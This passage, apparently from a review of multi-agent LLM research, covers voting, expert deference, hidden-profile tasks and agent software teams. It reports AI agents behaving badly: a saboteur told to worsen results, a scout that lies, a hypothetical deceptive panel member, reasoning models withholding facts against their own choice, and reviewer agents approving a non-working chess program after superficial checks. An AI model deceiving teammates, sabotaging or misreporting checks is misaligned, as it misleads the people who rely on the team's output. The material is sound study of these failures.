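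### Unanimity as a sign of confidence

Even when a vote adds little accuracy, the level of agreement can indicate which answers to trust. Kohli's nine models were right on 90.9% of the 319 items where they were unanimous, and on 63.1% of the items where they split. In Liu's experiments, a panel of four was unanimous on 85% of the problems in the broader maths set, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were right. On the science questions, only 76.9% of the unanimous answers were right. Users therefore need to know how reliable unanimity is for their type of question.

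Discussion makes agreement an even weaker sign that an answer is correct. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B answer 4,158 exam questions with up to ten options and then revise their answers three times. By the end, the three models agreed on 4,020 questions and were wrong on 586 of those, or 14.1% of all questions.

The models' first answers were a better guide to whether their final answer was correct. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and 469 of these (23.9%) ended in a unanimous wrong answer, compared with 117 (5.3%) of the 2,195 on which they had agreed from the start. Initially disputed questions are harder, so discussion didn't cause all of these errors. But the final answers alone don't show whether the models first disagreed, so a system should record the first answers too.

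Wang's group designed a method for deciding when to act on a debate's result and when to ask a person. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages them. It then uses questions with known answers to find a threshold that the right option's average probability reaches about 95% of the time. For a new question, the system keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it passes the question to a person.

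This technique, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the options kept will include the right one on at least 95% of similar questions on average. When only one option remains, it may be right less than 95% of the time. In maths, the threshold after the last round was 26%. In law, the right option sometimes received almost no probability, so the threshold fell to 0.3% and the system kept an average of seven options.

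The table shows how often the system kept more than one option, and so asked for a person, when the agents had ended in agreement:

| Subject | Unanimous and wrong | Unanimous and right |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Maths | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% | 31.9% |

Overall, the system referred about 480 of the 586 wrong unanimous answers to a person, but it also referred about 1,100 right ones. About 96% of the remaining unanimous answers were right, compared with 85% of all unanimous answers. The system separated right from wrong answers well in physics and chemistry, but in law it referred nearly everything to a person. A version that acted as soon as it was down to one option settled only 6.2% of the law questions.

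A simpler rule, under which the system acted only when the top option's average probability was at least 95%, worked about as well. It held back 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones. This rule doesn't require questions with known answers, but it has no guarantee and doesn't give the person a shortlist of plausible options.

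## Teams that contain an expert

A majority vote gives every member the same weight, which wastes knowledge if one member knows much more than the others. Discussion can help such a team more than a team of equals, because the other members can identify the expert and adopt its answer. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do this. It uses a standard from psychology, where a team shows weak synergy if it does better than its average member, and strong synergy if it does at least as well as its best one.

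### Finding the expert and using the expert

In the main experiments, four agents first answer alone, then state their answers to the team and talk for four rounds, even if they agree sooner. They speak in random order, have no assigned roles and read the whole discussion. Each agent then gives a final answer separately, and a majority vote decides the team's answer, with ties broken at random.

Two of the tasks are old classroom exercises. In one, a crew has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by their value for survival. The other, Lost at Sea, poses the same problem after a fire on a yacht. The team's error is the sum of the distances between each item's place in its ranking and its place in a ranking by NASA or the US Coast Guard. For example, an item ranked third that belongs first adds 2 to the error. A random ranking of 15 items has an average error of about 75. In the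 remaining task, the team ranks four candidates for student president, and a random ranking has an average error of 5.

To create an expert, the researchers gave one agent the official reasoning about each item's usefulness or, in the election task, facts about the candidates that the other agents lacked. They then compared a team that didn't know who the expert was, a team that did, and the expert working alone. If naming the expert lowers the team's error, the team had trouble identifying the expert. If a team that knows who the expert is still has a higher error than the expert alone, it failed to use the expert.

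The instructions that named the expert were forceful. They told the agents to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging. These are the average errors over about 30 runs, with the expert's own error taken from the runs in which the team knew who the expert was:

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named |
|---|---|---|---|
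| Moon survival | 14.8 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lost at Sea | 20.0 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Naming the expert made no difference on the moon task and little on Lost at Sea. In both, the team's error stayed 10.6 points above the expert's. Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams mainly fail to use the expert, rather than to find one. The election results fit this less well. Naming the expert removed 1.6 of the 3.6 points between the team and the expert, so finding the expert was almost half of the problem. Election teams that didn't know who the expert was did worse than a random ranking, because the facts everyone shared pointed to the wrong candidate.

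To test whether long conversations cause errors by themselves, the researchers also gave all four agents the expert's information. These teams had errors of 16.2 on the moon task, 19.1 on Lost at Sea and 1.8 in the election, close to those of a single expert. Discussion therefore did little harm when all the agents were equally well informed, although this control had only nine runs per task.

The wording of the instructions mattered more than Pappu's group acknowledge. They used software to search for a better prompt for the moon task, and it found one that described copying the expert's ranking exactly as the safest strategy. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, while the expert's was 13.6. The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that the discussion is at fault, not the prompt. But the new prompt removed two thirds of the original gap, so the agents could follow an expert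 when the instructions were blunt enough, although a team that only copies its expert doesn't need a discussion.

All the survival and election results come from two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Larger models might follow the expert more readily.

### A compromise over a heating unit

One moon transcript shows how a team can fail to use an expert's knowledge. Every agent knew that Agent 1 was the expert. Agent 3 supported moving a portable heating unit up to 7th place because of the moon's extreme temperatures, and hoped to "find a balance". Agent 1 refused, explaining that the crew would be on the light side of the moon and that spacesuits regulate temperature. Agent 2 replied that Agent 1 had raised valid points, but proposed 8th place as a compromise.

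The proposal was just one place below the one the expert had rejected, and Agent 2 found no fault in the expert's reasons. Such a concession can be expensive. Suppose that the heating unit belongs in 13th place and that the expert has correctly placed it and the five items above it. Moving the unit up to 8th puts it five places out and pushes five other items down by one place each:

5 + 5 × 1 = 10

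A single compromise of this size would account for nearly all of the 10.6 points between the team and the expert.

Pappu and colleagues interpret these exchanges using the preemption thesis, an idea from the philosophy of authority. It holds that people who recognise a genuine expert should let the expert's judgement replace their own, instead of weighing it as one more piece of evidence. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro label whether agents who disagreed with the expert's ranking deferred or proposed a compromise, and whether the expert held firm or gave way. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels.

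The table shows how the frequency of each behaviour correlated with the team's extra error, meaning its error minus the expert's. A positive correlation means that teams with more of the behaviour tended to do worse.

| Behaviour | Moon survival | Lost at Sea | Student president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others defer to the expert | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Others propose a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
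| Expert holds firm | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

On the moon and election tasks, teams did better when the other members deferred to the expert and worse when they compromised. None of the Lost at Sea correlations is statistically significant, even though those teams fell just as far short of their expert as the moon teams did. Compromise may have caused that shortfall too, but the labels don't show it.

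The stronger correlations don't establish a cause either. Conversations with more disagreement have more occasions for compromise, and may also end in worse rankings for other reasons. The analysis combines teams of Claude agents, teams of GPT agents and mixed teams, so a model that compromises more might also be worse at ranking. There is better causal evidence from the test in which the researchers changed the prompt to tell agents to copy the expert, and the error fell.

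### Agreeableness as a possible cause

Pappu's group suggest that the agents compromise partly because developers train models to be helpful and agreeable, but they say they haven't tested this hypothesis. A test would compare the same models before and after that training. *The Cost of Consensus* goes further and describes the failure to dissent as "largely an artifact" of training on human feedback, but its experiments don't make that comparison.

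In the comparison by Du's group, feedback-trained agents reached consensus more often, which supports part of the hypothesis. But this doesn't explain why agents would compromise, because an agreeable agent could also reach consensus by accepting everything the expert proposed. Explaining compromise requires a further assumption, such as that agents try to please all their teammates at once. Some of the same researchers later looked for better discussion rules in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026).

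### One expert among more agents

Pappu and colleagues repeated the survival and election tasks with teams of two, four and eight agents, each with one expert. Larger teams fell further short of the expert on every task, whether or not the agents knew who the expert was. The correlations between team size and the extra error ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. They suggest that more members create more pressure to compromise, or that a longer discussion is harder to follow.

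The voting rule may also contribute. Complete rankings of 15 items will seldom be identical, and if the vote compares complete rankings that all differ, the tie rule picks one at random. Suppose that the expert's ranking has an error of 15, every other agent's has an error of 30, and nobody changes its mind. The expected error of the team's answer is then:

| Agents | Chance of picking the expert's ranking | Expected error |
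|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 26.3 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 28.1 |

Larger teams would do worse even if their members never compromised, so the finding shows only that adding uninformed agents weakens an expert's influence on the result. It doesn't show how much of the loss happens in the conversation.

It also doesn't show that larger teams are worse in general. In *Group composition and performance*, Bottger found that larger groups of people did better on the same moon task, though each added member helped less than the last. A larger group of people is more likely to include somebody with good judgement, whereas every agent that Pappu's group added was a non-expert.

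### A saboteur in the team

Averaging might protect a team against a harmful member. To test this, Pappu's group gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team's result worse. The other agents had only the models' existing knowledge of survival. The saboteur did little damage on either survival task. The researchers propose that diluting individual views limits both experts and saboteurs, so a team that learned to follow experts might become easier to mislead.

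The trade-off is plausible, but the two experiments are hard to compare because the agents had instructions to trust the expert and none to trust the saboteur. A fairer comparison would name the saboteur as the expert. A team that copies its named expert exactly would probably do very badly in that test, while a team that compromises might limit the damage.

The saboteur's task was also hard because the worst possible ranking puts the most useful items at the bottom, an error other agents can easily notice. A saboteur might have had more success with a mostly sensible ranking that contained one or two plausible errors. Each condition had only three runs, so the experiment could have missed moderate harm.

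### How groups of people use their experts

Pappu and colleagues say that human teams, unlike the agents in their study, reliably perform as well as their expert once they know who it is. The study didn't test any people, and the evidence on human teams is more mixed than this suggests.

In one of the studies they cite, *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (2014), Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues had Dutch students in 79 groups rank the items from the same moon task, first alone and then together. On average, the groups did as well as their best member, although nobody had told them who that was. Groups that received no advice on how to decide scored 2.5 points worse than their best member. Groups that first read how ants follow the most successful forager, and then devised their own rule, scored 3.1 points better than their best member.

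These students came much closer to their best member than the language models did, but the best student had no inside information. On a similar task about surviving a Canadian winter, 48 groups of Romanian students scored 5.5 points worse than their best member and no better than their average member.

Groups of people can also match an expert without deferring to them completely. *Expertise in Group Problem-Solving* (Bonner, 2000) studied groups of three solving a code-breaking puzzle in which letters stand for numbers. The best member had about twice as much influence as each of the others, yet the groups performed as well as the best of three people working alone.

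Bonner's groups probably benefited from working on a highly demonstrable task, meaning one where a group can easily recognise correct reasoning once somebody has stated it. A member who worked out what a letter stood for could show the others why, so they didn't have to take it on trust. Survival rankings are harder to prove right, so a group depends more on knowing whom to believe.

Knowing who the expert is seems to help people. *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* (Baumann and Bonner, 2013) reports that groups in which everyone knows who is expert at what weigh information better and generally perform better. Naming the expert had no such effect on the models in the moon task.

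People also average their opinions. *Making better decisions in groups* describes an "equality bias", a tendency in small groups to give every opinion the same weight despite differences in ability. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes experiments in which pairs of people had to detect a faint signal. When the experimenters made the task harder for one partner, pairs that talked freely did worse than the better partner alone. The loss disappeared when partners could report their confidence only through a non-verbal system supplied by the experimenters. Training for agreeableness therefore can't be the only possible source of compromise with a less able partner.

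### A different expert for each question

On ordinary benchmarks, nobody has to plant an expert, because different models get different questions right. Pappu's group put together a mixed team of four models for each of five benchmarks and tested it on 100 questions. The strongest members included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the percentages of right answers:

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion, expert not named | Best member | Discussion, expert named | Perfect selector |
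|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult exam questions (MMLU Pro) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

Pappu and colleagues state in their conclusion that teams fall short by 6.3% to 41.1% "even when told who the expert is". Their table doesn't support that wording. The 41.1% comes from Humanity's Last Exam, and it compares teams that did not know the expert with a perfect selector:

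(47.5 − 28) ÷ 47.5 = 41.1%

For teams that did know, the gap is much smaller:

(47.5 − 36) ÷ 47.5 = 24.2%

On the other four benchmarks, teams that knew the expert fell 3.7% to 6.5% short of the perfect selector.

Even the teams without this knowledge did fairly well compared with their best member, a standard that a real system could meet. On four benchmarks they scored within two points of that member, a difference of one or two questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, discussion doubled the score of a plain vote, so the agents must often have worked out whom to follow. However, the discussion took at least 24 model calls, and a user who already knew which model was best could have got a slightly better result from one call.

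Competition maths was the exception, with a shortfall of 10.5 points. Its team contained the weakest models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which solved only 33.5% of the problems on its own. The form of the discussion also mattered. Most of the shortfall disappeared when the same team used Du's debate procedure (scoring 70%) or when agents could stay silent in any round (71%).

Teams that were told which member was the expert beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks, but this isn't evidence of strong synergy, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the expert separately for each question. If any agents had answered correctly, the researchers named one of them at random. A team that always copied the named agent would therefore have answered correctly whenever any member had. GPT-5 working alone had no comparable help, since nobody told it when it was wrong and a weaker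 model was right.

For the short factual questions, the search for better wording produced a prompt that described the expert's answer as "known to be correct", but the team still scored 2.3 points below the perfect selector. On science and maths, the search kept the original prompt, which only called the agent the "relative expert on this topic", and teams with a named expert scored 7 and 12 points higher than teams without one. The agents made considerable use of the label, more than they had in the moon task.

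Without a label, a team needs some other sign of who is competent. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, prove that for a team to beat its best member, two gains must together exceed the loss from giving influence to the wrong agents. One gain comes from different agents being best on different questions, and the other comes from averaging different beliefs.

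A rough version of this calculation, using accuracy alone, fits the scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Choosing the right agent for each question could have added 18.5 points to the best member's score. Teams without a named expert scored 19.5 points below that perfect-selection score, which put them one point below the best member. Teams with a named expert scored 11.5 points below it, which put them seven points above the best member.

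In experiments by Bause's group, an agent's influence depended mainly on its confidence relative to the others, measured by how strongly its first answer favoured one option. If nobody has identified the expert, it will therefore tend to prevail when it is also the most confident agent, but a confident agent that is wrong can prevail instead.

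## Teams whose members hold different facts

In many teams, no member could do the whole task alone, because each knows something the others don't. One agent may read a server's logs while another reads the customer's complaint, and the cause of the fault may be clear only from both. Voting can't give the members the facts they lack, however many vote, so they have to tell each other what they know.

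### Shared facts that favour the wrong choice

Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles. In these tasks, the facts that all members share favour a wrong choice, and the facts that only single members know reveal the right one. Suppose that a panel of four must choose between two candidates to run a library, and that every fact counts equally:

| Fact | Favours | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
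| Has run a larger library | Birch | All four |
| Speaks two languages | Birch | All four |
| Can start next week | Birch | All four |
| Has excellent references | Alder | All four |
| Raised money for a new building | Alder | Member 1 |
| Halved staff turnover | Alder | Member 2 |
| Doubled the number of young readers | Alder | Member 3 |
| Kept within budget for eight years | Alder | Member 4 |

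All four members know the same three facts in Birch's favour, and each knows two in Alder's, so they all prefer Birch. Together they know five facts in Alder's favour, which makes Alder the right choice. A vote before the discussion would be unanimous and wrong. Even a perfect method for selecting the best of the members' initial answers would fail, because no member starts with the right one.

One member mentioning a private fact isn't enough to change the outcome. If only member 1 does, the other three see a tie and member 1 still prefers Birch. If member 2 also mentions one, members 3 and 4 switch to Alder, while members 1 and 2 see a tie. Once a third member mentions one, all four prefer Alder.

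If the members exchanged only their preferences, each would hear three more votes for Birch. Exchanging probabilities can fail too. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. If there are two equally common types, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match whichever type it has seen, so the agents need to share the connector types, not just the probabilities, to tell whether they match. In a test with 60 orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers, and passing on the specifications gave 60.

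*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the hidden profile design. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Agents in later experiments by Pappu's group faced a similar task. The best candidate had eight strengths and the others had four each. When every student read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each student read only two of the eight strengths, 18% of groups did, even though the experimenters had warned the students that their information might differ. In one version, support for the best candidate fell from 25% before the discussion to 20% after it, while support for the main rival rose from 61% to 75%.

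Stasser and Titus explain this partly by counting who can bring up a fact. If each member mentions any given fact with a probability of 30%, the group will hear a private fact 30% of the time. It will hear a fact that all four know far more often:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

People also tend to recall and mention facts that support their current preference, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that members may forget facts because they have too much to remember. Forgetting is less likely to be the problem in groups of agents, since a short list of facts stays in each agent's context.

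### Sixty-five tasks for groups of agents

Li, Naito and Shirado built a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, mostly in groups of four, without telling the agents that their facts differed. After discussion, an average of 30.1% of the agents' final answers were right, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts.

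In one task, four agents act as village leaders who must choose an evacuation route. One knows the river has risen almost to the bridge, and another knows a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows a fire has stopped the truck. The bridge and the tunnel are therefore both unsafe, but an agent can easily miss the importance of its own fact until it hears the matching one.

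The researchers gave this task and two similar ones to groups of people, who had 15 minutes to chat. The table shows the percentages of right individual answers:

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for the agents, although the agents were better at the tasks when they had all the facts. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt limited each agent's message to one or two sentences. Across the full benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-5 nano gained nothing from discussion. Li and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicts how well its groups will do.

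Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, the researchers wrote new tasks for groups of more than four, with a private fact for every member, so these groups had more facts to gather.

### Facts that go unsaid, unheard or unused

A group can miss a decisive fact because its holder never mentions it, because the others overlook it, or because they draw the wrong conclusion from it. To find out which was happening, Li's group changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks. In one version, every agent began by stating everything it knew. In another, an additional agent summarised the facts that had come up so far. A structured version had two rounds in which each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then weighed the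 evidence and voted. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Summary after each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Structured exchange | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent states all its facts first | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The table's scores for ordinary discussion are suspiciously low compared with those on the full benchmark, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0%, and GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the four-agent tasks. The table therefore probably exaggerates the gains, but scores above 90% are high compared with either set of results.

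Li and colleagues conclude that agents can combine facts once they have them, but fail to bring them out in discussion. The evidence for this is good for GPT-4.1 but weaker for Gemini, which gained a lot from summaries. A summary can't contain a fact that nobody has mentioned, so this gain suggests that Gemini's agents had often stated useful facts that the others then overlooked.

The choice of tasks also favoured this conclusion. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80% of the time when they had every fact. This filter would have removed tasks in which the facts were hard to combine. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports the opposite problem. In its 1,620 experiments, agents actively exchanged information but failed to combine it. Chu and Shen found a milder version of this problem. When an agent received a complete table of 1,024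 entries in a compressed code, it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when it could reason for longer.

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often agents share enough facts and how well they use them. Five agents chose between two job candidates, and each could reveal one private fact per round. A group's accuracy is roughly the share of rounds in which it has revealed enough facts, multiplied by the chance that it then answers correctly. If those figures are 50% and 80%, for example, the group is right about 40% of the time. GPT-4o mini revealed enough facts more often than models that reason at length before answering, but used them less well. The reasoning models tended to reveal facts that supported their own choice and withhold those that counted against it, as Stasser and Titus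 had described in people.

Mansuri's group also calculated how much silence a group can afford when only a few of its members are right. Let *c* be the rate at which agents publicly side with a majority they privately disagree with, and *a* the rate at which they then adopt its view. Let *γ* be the rate at which open disagreement corrects agents, minus the rate at which it misleads them. In each round, the number of agents that are right changes by a factor of:

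1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the correct minority grows by 16% per round when agents hide 40% of their disagreements and shrinks by 17% when they hide 70%. It stays the same size when they hide a fraction *γ* ÷ (*γ* + *a*) of them, or about 55%.

On the hiring task, groups that were further above their break-even point gained less from discussion. Telling agents to state honest disagreement increased the gain. However, the measure of hidden disagreement also counts agents that changed their minds after hearing a good argument. The formula also leaves out the facts, and groups recovered from wrong majorities more often than it predicts when agents shared private facts.

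*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* seems at first to show that agents rarely keep facts to themselves. In this study, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used language models to label what went wrong in 3,211 failed discussions of exam questions, financial reports, programming problems and other tasks. A discussion could have several labels:

| Label | Discussions | Share |
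|---|---|---|
| Poor information sharing | 29 | 0.9% |
| Evidence or tool result ignored or not shared | 300 | 9.3% |
| Useful correction ignored | 494 | 15.4% |
| Wrong interpretation kept after a correction | 1,993 | 62.1% |

In most of these discussions, all the agents had the same question and often the same evidence, so little could go unsaid. The low figure for poor sharing therefore doesn't contradict Li's result. The study is more informative about what happens after an agent speaks, and suggests that agents often fail to act on a correction. The 9.3% figure doesn't separate silence from inattention, because its label covers both.

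Pitre and colleagues report that agents kept a wrong interpretation in 60% of failed discussions and 8% of successful ones. That comparison probably overstates the difference, because the model that labelled the failed discussions was asked to find the cause of a known failure, while the one that labelled the successful discussions wasn't told how they had ended.

### A lone witness and a liar

In August 2026, Anthropic published a hidden-profile test with newer models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, with 400 episodes per model. The right option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, a Claude model at the top of the range tested, and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents voted at random, the right option would get at least three votes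 31% of the time, so the other models did little better than chance at best. The votes alone don't show whether Mythos 5 agents shared more facts or paid more attention to the ones they heard.

Anthropic also tested whether an agent can detect a liar. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which road to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

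Suppose traffic moves at 60 km/h on the north road and 50 km/h on the south road. Two honest scouts report 60 for the north road, and a third scout lies and reports 20. A listener that averages the three reports gets 47 and wrongly takes the south road. A listener that ignores the liar's report because it contradicts the other two takes the north road. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the correct road about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

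More scepticism helps the listener but would harm the library panel. If the panel's members disregarded every fact that only one person reported, they would lose all four private facts and choose Birch by three facts to one. If they believed every report, they would choose Alder, but a listener that did the same would take the wrong road. Anthropic argues that simply making agents more or less sceptical can't fix both failures.

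An agent could avoid this conflict by rejecting reports that other members' facts contradict and accepting undisputed ones. The lying scout contradicts others who have seen the same road, while Member 1's report about the new building conflicts only with the panel's preference for Birch, not with any other fact. An agent that followed this rule could do well in both tests, as Mythos 5 did.

The conflict is harder to avoid when nobody can check a claim that only one member reports. Suppose member 4 secretly wants Birch to get the job and falsely claims that Alder stole from a previous employer. The claim contradicts nothing the other members know and, like the honest private facts, it comes from only one member. The panel could avoid accepting the lie by distrusting all such reports, but then it would miss Alder's strengths. Neither of Anthropic's tests includes a member who lies like this.

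### Reputation and other institutions

People have institutions that help with this problem. Anthropic points out that people risk their reputations when they manipulate others, that courts discount witnesses with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness, and that markets combine information from many people. Agents have few equivalents. Anthropic proposes developing them, but its experiments don't test any.

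A record of past reports would help a listener decide whom to believe. Suppose that one scout in four is a liar who lies half the time. If other scouts have confirmed five of a scout's reports, the chance that this scout is the liar falls from 25% to about 1%:

(0.25 × 0.5⁵) ÷ (0.25 × 0.5⁵ + 0.75) = 0.010

This works only if the liar doesn't plan ahead. A liar who does could tell the truth five times to build a good record and then lie about the decision that matters most.

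Reputation also requires agents to have lasting identities and listeners to remember them, but most debate systems keep no memory between debates. An operator can escape an agent's bad record by copying the agent or restarting it under a new name. Several agents with good records may also share the same errors. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) recommends that a group's shared memory not present the number of agents that stated a fact as evidence for it when the agents' sources aren't independent.

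Tracking agents' reputations doesn't bring out facts that nobody mentions, and it could make agents more likely to stay silent. If an agent loses reputation for reporting something false but not for keeping quiet, it has a reason to withhold any fact it isn't sure of. Requiring agents to share facts before they vote addresses silence more directly, and Li's structured exchange provides some evidence that this works. But in most of Li's tasks each agent had only one private fact, so sharing one or two facts per round could reveal nearly everything. In a real project, an agent might have thousands of facts and would still have to judge which ones the others need.

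Prompting groups of people to share facts can also help, though the effect is smaller. In a hidden-profile experiment in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups revealed an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate without help and 2.3 when a language model guided the discussion.

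## Teams that build software

Agents can settle an exam question by voting because their answers are short enough to compare. Five agents asked to write a calendar program will write five different programs, and a vote can't combine them. For long tasks, teams usually divide the work among the agents instead. How far one agent's approval of another's work can be trusted then depends on how the approving agent checks it.

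### A software company made of agents

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) organised agents like the staff of a software company, with roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5. A project goes through design, coding and testing, and at each step two agents talk, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. If a user asks for a board game, the first pair settles the design, and a programmer then writes the code and fills in the unfinished parts. A reviewer reads the code for faults, and a tester runs it and reports the error messages.

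Each pair passes on its solution without the conversation that led to it. This keeps the next pair's context short but hides any doubts expressed in that conversation.

A step ends when the agent carrying out the instructions starts its reply with a marker showing that the two agents have reached consensus. It also ends after two revisions that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. None of these rules requires the program to work. The code may stay unchanged because the reviewer has no more complaints or because the programmer can't fix the fault.

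To see what each step added, Qian's group stopped projects at different points. These are the percentages of programs that contained no unfinished code and that ran:

| Stopped after | No unfinished code | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 41.0 | 77.0 |
| Filling in unfinished parts | 62.5 | 74.0 |
| Review | 57.5 | 81.0 |
| Testing | 56.0 | 88.0 |

Review helped, but 19% of the reviewed programs still didn't run, which starting them would have revealed. Testing reduced that share to 12%. Running is also a low standard, since a board game can start without errors and still ignore the rules. To check whether a program matched the request, the researchers measured only the similarity between numerical representations of the request and the code, and it hardly changed from step to step.

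ChatDev produced a running program 88% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes a program in one step. ChatDev also used three times as many tokens and could run its code before finishing. Much of its advantage came from the role descriptions. When Qian and colleagues removed them, the share of programs that ran fell to 58%. They found that a reviewer told to look carefully for bugs gave specific criticism, while one without a role gave vague advice. A single agent could receive the same instructions at different stages of its work, so this result doesn't show that the project needed several agents.

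### Documents in place of conversation

In the game of telephone, a message changes a little each time a player whispers it to the next. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, feared that agents would distort a project in the same way, so theirs exchange documents with a fixed format:

| Role | What it hands on |
|---|---|
| Product manager | A list of requirements and descriptions of how people will use the program |
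| Architect | The files, data structures and connections between the parts |
| Project manager | Tasks for the engineers |
| Engineer | Code |
| Quality engineer | Test cases |

The agents post these documents in a shared pool. Each agent reads only the kinds of document its role needs and starts work once it has everything it depends on. There may be no discussion, and an agent accepts a design by building on it.

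Hong and colleagues report that in the first versions, agents reviewed code by reading it and overlooked errors. The researchers then had the engineer agent write small tests, run them and revise the code up to three times. This raised the success rate on two sets of short programming problems by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points. The problems came with tests the engineer agent hadn't written, so the gain wasn't just from agents passing their own tests. On larger projects, human corrections fell from 2.25 to 0.83 per program, while token use rose by 27%.

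Each group found that its own system was better. In Qian's tests, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. In Hong's tests, MetaGPT scored 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25 on a scale from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless). Hong's comparison used only seven projects, and the two groups chose different tasks and measures, so we can't tell from the results which way of passing on work is better.

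### How software teams fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected 1,642 traces (complete records of a team's messages and actions) from seven systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Human experts read about 150 traces and listed 14 kinds of failure. They refined the definitions until separate readers agreed closely (0.88 out of 1, after allowing for chance agreement). A language model then used the list to label the whole collection.

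| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for missing details (6.8%) |
| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

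Several of the most common failures can also occur with a single agent, such as repeating a step or acting against its own reasoning, though the researchers count the latter as misalignment between agents. Each type's share is its fraction of all labelled failures, with minor failures counted the same as ones that ruined the project. The shares therefore don't show how much better the teams would have done with perfect coordination.

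One of ChatDev's chess programs passed every review, but nobody could use it to play chess. The reviewing agents had made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but hadn't compared the program's behaviour with the rules of the game. A simple test would have been to attempt an illegal move and see whether the program refused it.

Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev while keeping the same underlying model. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4%. Adding a step to check the program against the user's overall aim, which the chess reviewers had not done, raised it by 15.6%. The failures were therefore partly due to how the team was set up.

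### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

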